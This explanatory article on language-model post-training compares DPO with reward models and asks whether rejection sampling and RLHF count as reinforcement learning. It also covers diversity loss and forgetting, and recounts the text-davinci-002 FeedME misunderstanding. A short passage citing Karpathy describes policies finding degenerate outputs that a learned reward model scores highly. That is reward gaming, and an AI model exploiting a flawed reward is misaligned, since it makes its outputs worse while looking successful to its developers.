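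Shi and colleagues give more exact support for the idea that simple rewards are easier to learn. In their example, a model writes two tokens, and only k of d features of the first token affect the score. The error in learning the score from n comparisons falls roughly as k log d / n for a reward model that exploits this simplicity, but no faster than d / n for DPO. With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, these rates are about 69 / n and 1,000 / n, ignoring constants. DPO needs more data because the best probability for the first token also depends on what the reference model would write next, which depends on the other features too. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model learned preferences better than DPO when data was scarce.

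### A reply based on wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that DPO's implicit reward can separate right answers from wrong ones even if the policy almost never writes a right one. Having to learn to write as well as judge therefore doesn't necessarily make the implicit reward less accurate. The implicit reward depends on how likely the policy is to write an answer compared with the reference model. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts and the policy is seven times as likely to write it, the implicit reward is clearly positive, but the policy is still useless for finding the answer.

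One test of this used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. They are easy to check but generally hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, DPO's implicit reward scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but the DPO policy itself generated no valid routes.

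Razin and colleagues argue that the implicit reward relies too much on exact wording. An ordinary reward model scores a response from its hidden state, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The implicit reward is a sum over the specific tokens in the response, so raising it for one response can lower it for a paraphrase. To show this, they wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of scorer to score agreement higher. Both learned the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models were right every time and the implicit rewards only about 2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

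The difference was smaller with real preference data. Across six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary reward models were generally more accurate than the implicit reward on paraphrased and translated responses. The implicit reward did about as well or better on new subjects, such as mathematics and code when the models had been trained on general chat.

This is a good explanation of why DPO's scores are often less accurate, and it weakens the fifth explanation's broad claim that reward models generalise better. It does less to weaken Swamy and colleagues' account of why DPO's policies are worse, because in the Hamiltonian test DPO learned to judge routes almost perfectly without learning to write them. Reinforcement learning might not have helped there either, since it can't reward valid routes if the policy never writes any.

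### What happens with fresh labels

The benefit of online training is easier to explain when every new response gets a genuine label. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses online DPO in a simplified setting where each round samples new pairs from the current policy and an accurate judge labels them. A better policy produces more of the responses that matter, so the next round of comparisons is more informative.

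Online DPO needs a number of labels proportional to log(1/ε) to reach an error of ε, while any method that samples only from the starting policy needs a number proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, these are about 5 and 10,000, before multiplying by a shared factor that depends on how well the sampled responses cover the good ones. Kim and colleagues also show that two rounds can be enough for fast learning if the pairs are chosen carefully. These results don't explain the gap that Swamy and colleagues found, because the reward model in that work supplied no new human labels.

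*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found a similar result without fresh human labels. It fitted a separate preference model to a fixed dataset and used that model to label new responses. Repeated rounds of DPO on these labels consistently beat offline DPO, and the separate model judged the new responses more accurately than the implicit reward did. Because repeatedly generating and labelling responses takes a lot of computation, the paper proposes an offline method meant to keep some of the benefit.

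Training may not need to be fully online. In its review of earlier work, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that collecting new pairs after each round gave much stronger results than ordinary offline DPO. One study it covers found that this "semi-online" training could beat the fully online version if developers updated the reference model more often.

A separate judge doesn't always help. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own answers, then used it as a reward model. The policy improved no more than when the researchers only prompted the same model to judge. The source of the judge's training data also mattered. Larger judges trained on other models' responses became more accurate on those responses but didn't produce better policies. Even if judging is easier than writing in principle,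 a small model may not learn to judge well enough to help.

Papers also differ in what they call online and offline. *OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, describes DPO as an offline reinforcement learning method and uses it to avoid the cost of online training. A fine-tuned model attempted each task several times, and another language model scored the attempts. The researchers paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs across all tasks, and trained on them with DPO. Swamy and colleagues used almost the same procedure but called it online. They drew one batch of samples from the starting policy, scored them with a model and ran DPO on the best and worst.

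## Is training on a model's own best-rated outputs supervised or reinforcement learning?

Developers can also use ratings without PPO or the DPO loss, by fine-tuning a language model on the best of its own responses. This is called rejection sampling fine-tuning, and one round has four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. People, a reward model or an answer-checking program rate the responses.
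3. The developer keeps the best ones and discards the rest.
4. Supervised fine-tuning makes the kept responses more probable.

The improved model can then write the responses for another round. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) lists STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as methods that follow this pattern. *Lecture 2* of the RLHF Book treats rejection sampling as a natural step before full RLHF.

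The last step is supervised learning, since every kept response is a target with a weight of 1. But discarding a response is equivalent to giving it a weight of 0, so over the whole round the weights depend on ratings of the model's own outputs, as they do in reinforcement learning.

### The text-davinci-002 mix-up

The question came up because of a misunderstanding about one of OpenAI's models. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, the service developers use to access its models. It described RLHF as the core technique behind them and explained the reward model and PPO. In a footnote, it said the deployed versions were trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method".

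Many people therefore assumed that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002, one of the deployed models, with RLHF. A post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, attributed the model's mode collapse to RLHF. Mode collapse means that a model puts most of its probability on very few responses. For example, when asked for a random number between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The explanation was plausible because reinforcement learning tends to reduce the variety of a model's outputs.

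The author, who writes as janus, later published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected.

OpenAI then published an index of its models. As Jérémy Scheurer reported in a comment, the index listed text-davinci-002's training method as "FeedME", which meant supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI trained the model's successor, text-davinci-003, with PPO and a reward model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* called text-davinci-003 a "true" RLHF model, in contrast to text-davinci-002.

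RLHF could still have been an indirect cause. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the top-rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied their lack of variety. In later tests, text-davinci-003 did not share the preference for 97, but one heavy user found its poems much more like one another than those of text-davinci-002.

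In February 2025, another LessWrong post called the episode a clear case of OpenAI lying about its research. A commenter replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said the two models were the same. The mistake was easy to make without reading the documentation very carefully, and OpenAI had done little to correct it, though individual researchers had. The accuser asked for one example of someone who had understood correctly before the index appeared, and softened the charge to say that OpenAI had lied or had "at the very least" been extremely misleading.

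The word "misleading" seems fair. The footnote disclosed a difference, but readers could not have guessed from it that OpenAI had replaced PPO with supervised fine-tuning.

### The argument about the word

FeedME also led to an argument on LessWrong about what counts as reinforcement learning. One commenter noted that some people use "RLHF" only for PPO with a reward model, while others use it for any reinforcement learning whose reward comes from human reviewers, and that the broader usage would include FeedME. Another objected that FeedME was supervised training.

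The first commenter replied that fine-tuning on human demonstrations was not reinforcement learning, but repeatedly sampling responses, rating them and imitating the best ones was. This process steers a model towards high reward, and it resembles the online decision transformer, which researchers usually class as reinforcement learning.

The critic wanted two further features. One was credit assignment over time, which means working out which earlier choices led to a reward, so that the learner can reach the same good outcome by other routes. Suppose a program has recorded three trips between numbered places:

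- from 2 to 3, with a high reward
- from 1 to 4, with a medium reward
- from 1 through 2 to 5, with a low reward

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation, can combine the first and third trips to find that the best route from 1 goes through 2 to 3. Fine-tuning on the best trips would teach the program to go from 1 to 4, because no single trip follows the whole of the better route. The first commenter accepted this example.

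However, requiring credit assignment would exclude too much from reinforcement learning. The critic acknowledged that REINFORCE would also have to try the full route before learning it, and called REINFORCE "like 75% RL". RLOO and GRPO also give every token in a response the same weight, and a contextual bandit has no earlier choices to credit.

The critic's other requirement was that training should converge on the best response, even if it is only slightly better than the next. Whether rejection sampling does this depends on the ratings. If raters call both responses A and B "good", the developer keeps both, and more rounds won't teach the model that A is better. The critic compared this case to imitation learning. But if better responses are more likely to get a high rating, repeated rounds will eventually favour the best one.

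We can calculate the difference if we assume that each round of fine-tuning reproduces the kept responses in exactly their existing proportions. A response's new probability is then its old probability times its chance of being kept, divided by the average chance of being kept. The table shows how often the model writes A after each round if it starts by writing A, B, C and D 25% of the time each.

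| What the developer keeps | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every A and B, no C or D | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% of As, 40% of Bs, no C or D | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| The top-ranked of every four samples | 68% | 99% | Almost 100% |

In the first case, the information is lost when the raters give A and B the same label, so a different training algorithm could not recover it. PPO with the same labels as its reward would not favor A either. A ranking keeps the information because it always places A ahead of B.

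The loop can reach the same policy as RLHF with a KL penalty. If the chance of keeping a response is proportional to exp(score), one round gives the best policy for β = 1, and two rounds give the best policy for β = 0.5. With the earlier scores, A's probability rises to 64.4% and then 86.5%. The best policy under standard RLHF with a fixed β is a mixture like these, so standard RLHF wouldn't strictly meet the critic's second requirement.

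The critic eventually suggested discussing three properties separately: whether training is online, whether it assigns credit to individual states, and whether it converges on a sharp optimum. This is more useful than a yes-or-no answer, because rejection sampling can be online and converge on a sharp optimum without assigning credit to individual states. FeedME's samples came from a mix of earlier models, so OpenAI's version was less clearly online than the loop the first commenter described.

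### Fine-tuning as a lower bound on reward

Building on older work in robotics, Qin and Springenberg (2025) argue mathematically for the broader usage of "reinforcement learning" in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. They show that fine-tuning on selected responses maximises a lower bound on the average reward.

Let π_ref be the model that wrote the responses, and let R(y) be 1 if the developer keeps response y and 0 otherwise. For a single prompt, the average reward of a policy π is

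J(π) = the sum over all y of π(y) R(y) = the sum over all y of π_ref(y) × (π(y) / π_ref(y)) × R(y)

This requires π_ref to give some probability to every response that π can write. For any positive number x, x ≥ 1 + log x, and the two sides are equal only at x = 1. Setting x = π(y) / π_ref(y) gives

J(π) ≥ the sum over all y of π_ref(y) R(y) (1 + log π(y) − log π_ref(y))

Only log π(y) depends on the policy being trained. Since R(y) is 0 for every discarded response, the right-hand side is

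(share of responses kept) × (average of log π(y) over the kept responses) + constant

Supervised fine-tuning maximises this average. At the start, when π = π_ref, the bound equals the true average reward and has the same gradient. The first fine-tuning step is therefore, on average, a policy gradient step with a reward of 1 or 0. If fine-tuning finds the policy that maximises the bound, the true average reward can't fall.

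The bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from π_ref. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers. The left one pays 1 half the time and the right one always pays 1. Data comes from a player who pulls each equally often, so the successful pulls include twice as many on the right as on the left. A model fine-tuned on them pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time. The numbers below follow from the formula:

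| Share of pulls on the right | True average reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 67% | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| 90% | 0.950 | 0.642 |
| 100% | 1 | −∞ |

Fine-tuning stops at 67% because the bound peaks there, although the true reward keeps rising past that point. A second round, using new samples from the improved model, would raise the share to 80%.

Qin and Springenberg's weighted version gets a similar effect without new samples. It multiplies each kept example's weight by q(y) / π_ref(y), where q is a recent copy of the policy. Once the model pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time, right pulls get a weight of 1.33 and left pulls 0.67. The data already contains two right pulls for every left pull, so the weighted ratio is four to one. Training on it moves the model to 80% right pulls, and further updates approach 100%. The weights indirectly recover information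 about the discarded failures, because if the player tried both levers equally often and the left one has fewer successes, the left one must have failed more often.

Long responses make these weights unstable. If each of 500 tokens is 2% more likely under q than under π_ref, the whole response gets a weight of about 20,000. Qin and Springenberg therefore limit or smooth the weights.

A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the method on 1,000 carefully selected reasoning examples scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The competition has only 30 questions, so the difference is three questions. On a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%, and on another mathematics benchmark the two methods were nearly equal.

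These results don't test the theory very closely. The examples came from another company's model, whose probabilities weren't available, so Qin and Springenberg used the Qwen model's own starting probabilities in place of π_ref. In simulated robot control, where they could estimate π_ref from the data, weighting worked only slightly better than selecting examples by quality.

The lower bound explains why fine-tuning on good samples raises reward, but it only weakly supports the title's claim that this "is" reinforcement learning. The same inequality applies to ordinary classification. If a classifier samples labels from its predicted probabilities, its expected accuracy is at least 1 minus its average log loss. Accuracy can be treated as a reward, so by this argument training a spam filter would also be reinforcement learning.

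### Learning from rejected responses

Rejection sampling discards the model's bad responses instead of training on them. On hard prompts, few responses may be good enough to keep, so most of the computation used for sampling is wasted. Le Roux and colleagues also point out that without negative examples the policy stays closer to the model that generated the data, which limits how much it can improve before it needs new samples.

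Simply giving the bad responses a weight of −1 doesn't work on a fixed dataset. The loss can fall without limit as the probability of any one bad response approaches zero, and the model eventually breaks down. This is less of a problem when the model generates new samples throughout training, because it rarely generates responses that have become improbable.

Le Roux and colleagues avoid the problem by using ordinary fine-tuning on good responses and reducing the weight on each bad response as the model becomes less likely to produce it. They call the method reinforcement learning, even though its update on good responses is identical to supervised fine-tuning.

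Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, reach a similar result from the supervised side. In negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), a model answers mathematics questions and a program marks each answer right or wrong. Suppose that a share s of the old model's answers to a question are right. The old model is then a mixture of two distributions:

π_old = s × π_right + (1 − s) × π_wrong

The goal is to train a policy π to match π_right. Rearranging the formula shows what any such policy implies about the wrong answers:

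implied π_wrong = (π_old − s × π) / (1 − s)

NFT uses maximum likelihood to fit π to the right answers and the implied distribution to the wrong ones. Raising a wrong answer's probability under the implied distribution lowers its probability under π, so the model learns from its wrong answers through a supervised loss.

Chen and colleagues prove that if NFT gives harder questions more weight in a particular way, its gradient is the same as GRPO's as long as the policy has not changed since it wrote the answers. Suppose one of four answers is right, so s = 0.25:

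| | Right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| NFT, before weighting the question | 1 | −0.333 |
| NFT, after multiplying by √((1 − s) / s) = 1.732 | 1.732 | −0.577 |
| GRPO | 1.732 | −0.577 |

GRPO and NFT differ once the policy has moved away from the one that generated the answers. GRPO then gives no weight to some answers whose probabilities have already changed too much in the intended direction, while NFT reduces their weight more gradually.

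Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen models with several methods and averaged their scores on six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is another reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| GRPO | 49.5 | not reported |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

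On the larger model, rejection sampling achieved more than three-quarters of the best method's improvement. NFT closed most of the remaining gap, which suggests that much of reinforcement learning's advantage here came from learning from wrong answers as well as correct ones. Rejection sampling also made the model's outputs less varied over time, while NFT and DAPO made them more varied. This is further evidence that supervised fine-tuning on selected samples can reduce variety even without RLHF.

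### Ordinary fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, extend the comparison to fine-tuning on demonstrations. The gradient for a demonstrated response y\* can be written as an average over the policy's own responses:

∇ log π(y\*) = the average over y from π of (1 if y = y\*, otherwise 0) × (1 / π(y)) × ∇ log π(y)

This looks like a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly, multiplied by 1 / π(y). If the model would write the demonstration once in a hundred attempts, this factor is 100, which exactly offsets how rarely the demonstration would appear. Wu and colleagues argue that the factor overweights improbable text and makes the model generalise poorly.

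Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability. The tokens in the earlier three-token response have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. DFT uses these as the weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning gives every token a weight of 1.

Since π × ∇ log π = ∇π, DFT maximises the probability of each demonstrated token instead of its logarithm. It therefore directly maximises the model's expected accuracy at guessing the next token, which log loss only bounds.

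Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on five benchmarks rose from 15.9 to 18.0 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 31.6 with DFT. DFT also did better on the other four models, though the smallest LLaMA model scored only 3.2 with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.7 with DFT. Giving improbable tokens less weight probably suits models that already know much of the mathematics. It could hurt when the demonstrations contain facts the model doesn't know, because the tokens that state those facts would start with low probabilities.

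Wu and colleagues describe the reinforcement learning view of fine-tuning as "solely" a theoretical lens. During training, the model generates no responses and receives no ratings.

### What the equivalences leave open

Writing two updates in the same form doesn't make the learning problems the same. NFT and GRPO can share a gradient because both learn from graded samples of the model's own answers. DFT's update can also be written as a policy gradient, but its data consists of fixed demonstrations. The four tests separate these cases better than the formulas do:

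| | Feedback | Who writes the examples? | Data | Aim of each update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFT on demonstrations | Gives the target | People or another model | Fixed | Match the target |
| FeedME's rated samples | Grades a response | Mostly earlier models | Fixed during fine-tuning | Match the kept responses |
| Repeated rejection sampling | Grades a response | The model itself | Changes each round | Match the kept responses |
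| NFT | Grades a response | The model itself | Changes each round | Match the right answers and avoid the wrong ones |

FeedME is a mixed case, but it is accurate to call its final training step supervised fine-tuning. Repeated rejection sampling is reinforcement learning by the tests about feedback and data, though each update still uses a supervised loss. Over several rounds, training the model to match the best responses also raises its average rating, so the result of the last test depends on whether it is applied to a single update or the whole loop.

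Researchers disagree on the label even for the same algorithm. Chen and colleagues list rejection sampling fine-tuning under supervised methods and cite RAFT, a 2023 version of it, as an example. Wu and colleagues call RAFT offline reinforcement learning.

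## Is the whole procedure reinforcement learning, and does the name matter?

Researchers also disagree about whether the full pipeline is reinforcement learning. Its last step, the policy update, meets all four tests, but some researchers define the term differently and say the pipeline doesn't qualify. Some of their definitions would also exclude methods that textbooks cover as reinforcement learning.

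### One step and no outside world

In *RLHF without RL* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024), Panchenko argues that RLHF is not really online reinforcement learning, for two reasons. First, the model writes a response, receives a score and moves on to an unrelated prompt, so its choices never affect a later situation. Panchenko calls this a contextual bandit "at best". Second, a robot exploring a building finds out where the walls are, but a language model producing text at this stage gets no new information about people's preferences, because the scores contain only what was already in the rankings.

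Excluding one-step problems from reinforcement learning would exclude bandits, which have their own chapter in Sutton and Barto's textbook. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes OpenAI's PPO stage as a "bandit environment". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the one-step structure among several departures from the standard set-up. The reward also comes from a learned model, and the policy starts as a capable language model instead of a random one. Lambert finds the result "very distinct from traditional RL" but keeps the name.

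The point about information is a good one, and Swamy and colleagues' argument about redundant samples supports it, but as a definition it excludes too much. Some robots practise in a learned simulator, a network that predicts how the robot's surroundings will respond. This practice yields no new facts about the world, yet researchers call it model-based reinforcement learning. The definition would also exclude a Go program that plays against itself, since the rules already determine who wins every possible game. The answer also depends on whose information one counts. The scores give the developers no new information about people, but they do give the policy new information, because it has no other access to the rankings.

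Neither reason applies to the simulated robots and Atari games on which Christiano and colleagues tested RLHF, because those tasks involved long sequences of decisions and a simulator separate from the policy.

Collecting new rankings between rounds adds information from outside the training process, but doesn't change the number of steps. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers new models roughly every week, so they judged what the latest policy had written, and their judgements shaped the next one. The crowdworkers were then an outside environment, and the project as a whole was online, with very large batches. Within each round, the policy still trained against a frozen reward model.

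### A reward that imitates taste

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, objects to the reward instead. In *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), he imagines training AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the way developers train chatbots. People would compare perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions, a reward model would learn this "vibe check", and the program would learn to reach positions that score well.

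Karpathy expects the result to play badly, because people may like positions that don't lead to wins. The program would also soon find bad positions that happen to get very high scores. Language models do something similar when they start answering prompts with "The the the the the the", so developers have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

Karpathy's argument describes the method's limits well, and Gao and colleagues had already measured the second problem in 2022. It works less well as a definition, because reinforcement learning maximises whatever reward the learner receives, even if a designer chose that reward badly. If the reward had to be the true goal, a program with flawed scoring would not count as reinforcement learning. New rankings don't change Karpathy's verdict, because developers can add each exploit to the reward model's training data but he expects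 the policy to find others.

Karpathy still considers RLHF useful, partly because it is easier for a labeller to pick the best of several poems about paperclips than to write a good one.

In the same post, Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. Within months, DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained mainly by rewarding answers that a program could check. In December 2025, Karpathy wrote that such training leads models to develop strategies that look like reasoning (quoted in Willison, 2025). These rewards suit mathematics and code better than jokes or summaries, two of Karpathy's examples of tasks without an objective reward.

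### Any outside score

*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) defines reinforcement learning much more broadly, as any training in which the model writes its own answers and something outside it scores them, regardless of how the scores are turned into updates. This includes bandits and repeated rejection sampling. Goldberg notes that many researchers use the term more narrowly, for particular ways of working out which parts of an answer earned the score.

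Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, also define reinforcement learning by updates from the model's own outputs. Their survey leaves out offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed file of past actions and rewards, though they acknowledge that the term can include it. Later they use the same rearrangement as Wu and colleagues to write supervised fine-tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning, so their formula is broader than their definition.

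The table shows which methods would count as reinforcement learning under each requirement.

| Requirement | Contextual bandit | Offline reinforcement learning | Learned simulator | RLHF, one set of rankings | RLHF, new rankings each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices affect later situations (Panchenko) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New information arrives from outside (Panchenko) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
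| The reward is the real goal (Karpathy) | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| Something outside scores the model's own outputs (Goldberg) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(Panchenko asked only about online reinforcement learning, so excluding the offline kind is deliberate.)

Goldberg cares about the distinction because of a prediction from a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. If a developer fine-tunes a model on the correct answer to an obscure question and the model doesn't know the fact, it may learn to answer confidently without any basis. A model that writes its own answers and loses points for wrong ones should learn to guess less.

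One commenter objected that supervised models made up facts less often than RLHF models in the InstructGPT paper. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. Either way, the prediction depends on a scorer that can recognise made-up facts. If labellers can't recognise them, the reward model will learn to reward made-up facts too.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

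Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared the stages of the pipeline. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with PPO. They also used the reward model for best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries.

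Best-of-16 did better than PPO, and PPO did better than supervised fine-tuning, on both Reddit posts and unfamiliar news articles. All three did worse on the news articles by about the same amount, so PPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning didn't grow on unfamiliar text. Best-of-16 uses the reward model to pick the best of 16 outputs from the unchanged supervised model, so a reward model can produce this improvement without reinforcement learning.

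On instruction following, PPO did best, and its performance dropped the least on the hardest test, where a single prompt asked for several steps. The supervised model had learned from the outputs of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO, so PPO wasn't being compared with training on purely human demonstrations.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in later work on reasoning models gave supervised fine-tuning too little data. That work had produced the slogan that reinforcement learning generalises while supervised fine-tuning memorises. In the paper's experiments, training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO raised its average score on other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem improved mathematics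 about as much but did worse on the other tasks, though GRPO had learned from eight attempts at each problem.

When the supervised model trained on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as GRPO had produced, it came close to GRPO on the other tasks. When it also trained on about 98,000 incorrect solutions, it matched GRPO. Training on the same amount of data, with 90% from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from a larger model, gave better results than GRPO.

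The supervised model learned to imitate the incorrect solutions, which Hou and colleagues think still contained useful steps. A model can therefore generalise this well without updates that make wrong answers less likely. But most of the best data came from a model already trained with GRPO, so the experiment doesn't show that developers could have skipped reinforcement learning.

Formatting may also explain some of the original gap. One supervised model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing among ten options would give about 10%, so it probably failed to answer in a form the grading program could read.

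### Does it make outputs less varied?

Kirk and colleagues also had their models write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. PPO's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's. Some loss of variety follows from the objective, which favours high-scoring responses. In their experiments, a larger KL penalty reduced variety further, although it should have restored it.

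Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that supervised fine-tuning can cause a larger loss of diversity. They followed three versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models, and measured how much each model's 16 answers to a prompt differed in meaning. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

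| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think's fine-tuning data consisted of reasoning by only two other models, while Instruct's came from more sources. Narrow data is therefore a likely cause of Think's larger loss of variety, and it may also be a cause of text-davinci-002's. The first two rows aren't independent, because Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned model and regained some variety.

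Reinforcement learning can still narrow a model's answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct's reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity. But these stages used automatic checks instead of a reward model trained on rankings, so the averages don't contradict Kirk and colleagues' result for PPO.

Lower diversity can also come with better answers. Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's variety in creative writing, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all its variety, and the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

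### Why does it forget less?

Training on a new task can damage a model's older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use with both GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, trying dozens of settings. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, GRPO preserved older abilities better.

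GRPO trains the model on its own answers and also lowers the probability of wrong ones. To find out which of the two mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: less forgetting | GRPO: less forgetting |
| A fixed dataset | Supervised fine-tuning: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

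REINFORCE with these rewards amounts to rejection sampling fine-tuning with continually refreshed samples, and it uses the ordinary supervised loss on each correct answer. The difference in this experiment therefore comes from online sampling, not from negative examples or the loss.

Suppose a model answers a question with A 40% of the time, B 10%, C 30% and D 20%, and only A and B are correct. If it learns to reproduce its own correct answers in their existing proportions, it will write A 80% of the time and B 20%, and its divergence from the starting model will be log 2 = 0.69. If it learns instead from demonstrations that always give B, it will also always be right, but the divergence will be log 10 = 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping a model's own correct answers gives the smallest possible divergence for a model that is always correct.

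They also found that divergence on the new task predicted forgetting well. They measured the divergence in the opposite direction, which fitted slightly better, and got an R² of 0.71 for language models and 0.96 for a small image classifier. The classifier's task was to recognise whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the classifier's existing behaviour, supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

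Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also attribute reduced forgetting to online sampling, based on experiments with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers still caused more forgetting than GRPO, but forgetting fell substantially when the model generated new answers before each pass through the data.

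*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in training models to reason more briefly. Training with a supervised loss on continually resampled answers shortened the reasoning and preserved accuracy, while a version that resampled less often shortened it only modestly and substantially reduced accuracy.

The main challenge to this explanation comes from Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the student, to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each next token. Forgetting depended little on whether the student or the teacher generated the training responses, and far more on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at the lower rate, but fell by 11 to 14 points at a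 rate five times as high.

The earlier results are more likely explained by what the models were trained to match than by poor settings. In the earlier studies, changing the source of the answers also changed what the model learned to write, whereas the student in the newer study learned to match the teacher's probabilities whoever wrote the responses. Poor settings are probably not the explanation, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried dozens of settings. Chen and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but left supervised fine-tuning worse at the new task.

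Two papers from 2026 help explain why the target matters. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* traces most of the forgetting to tokens where the model confidently predicts something other than the target. These tokens cause very large updates, and the model's own samples contain few of them. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* shows in a simplified mathematical model that even correct demonstrations can cause forgetting if they also teach an arbitrary style. A reward for correctness alone doesn't favour any style.

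But distance from the starting model can't fully explain how much of its earlier performance a model keeps. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models moved almost equally far by one measure, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other kept 95%.

Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. rewarded correct answers and didn't use human rankings. Their findings may carry over to RLHF, but a reward model's mistakes could pull the policy in directions that a reliable check of the answers would not.

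### Where human preferences fit in 2026

Training recipes now combine human preferences with several other signals. The table follows Lambert's textbook and a survey by Lambert and Timbers (2026), *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where rewards come from automatic checks such as whether a final answer is right.

| Model | Stages | Use of preferences |
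|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Supervised fine-tuning, reward model, PPO | Train the reward model |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Reward model, rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, repeated over six rounds | Select responses and supply pairs for DPO |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, RLVR | Supply pairs for DPO |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning, reasoning RL, rejection sampling and more fine-tuning, final RL | Train reward models for general requests in the final stage |

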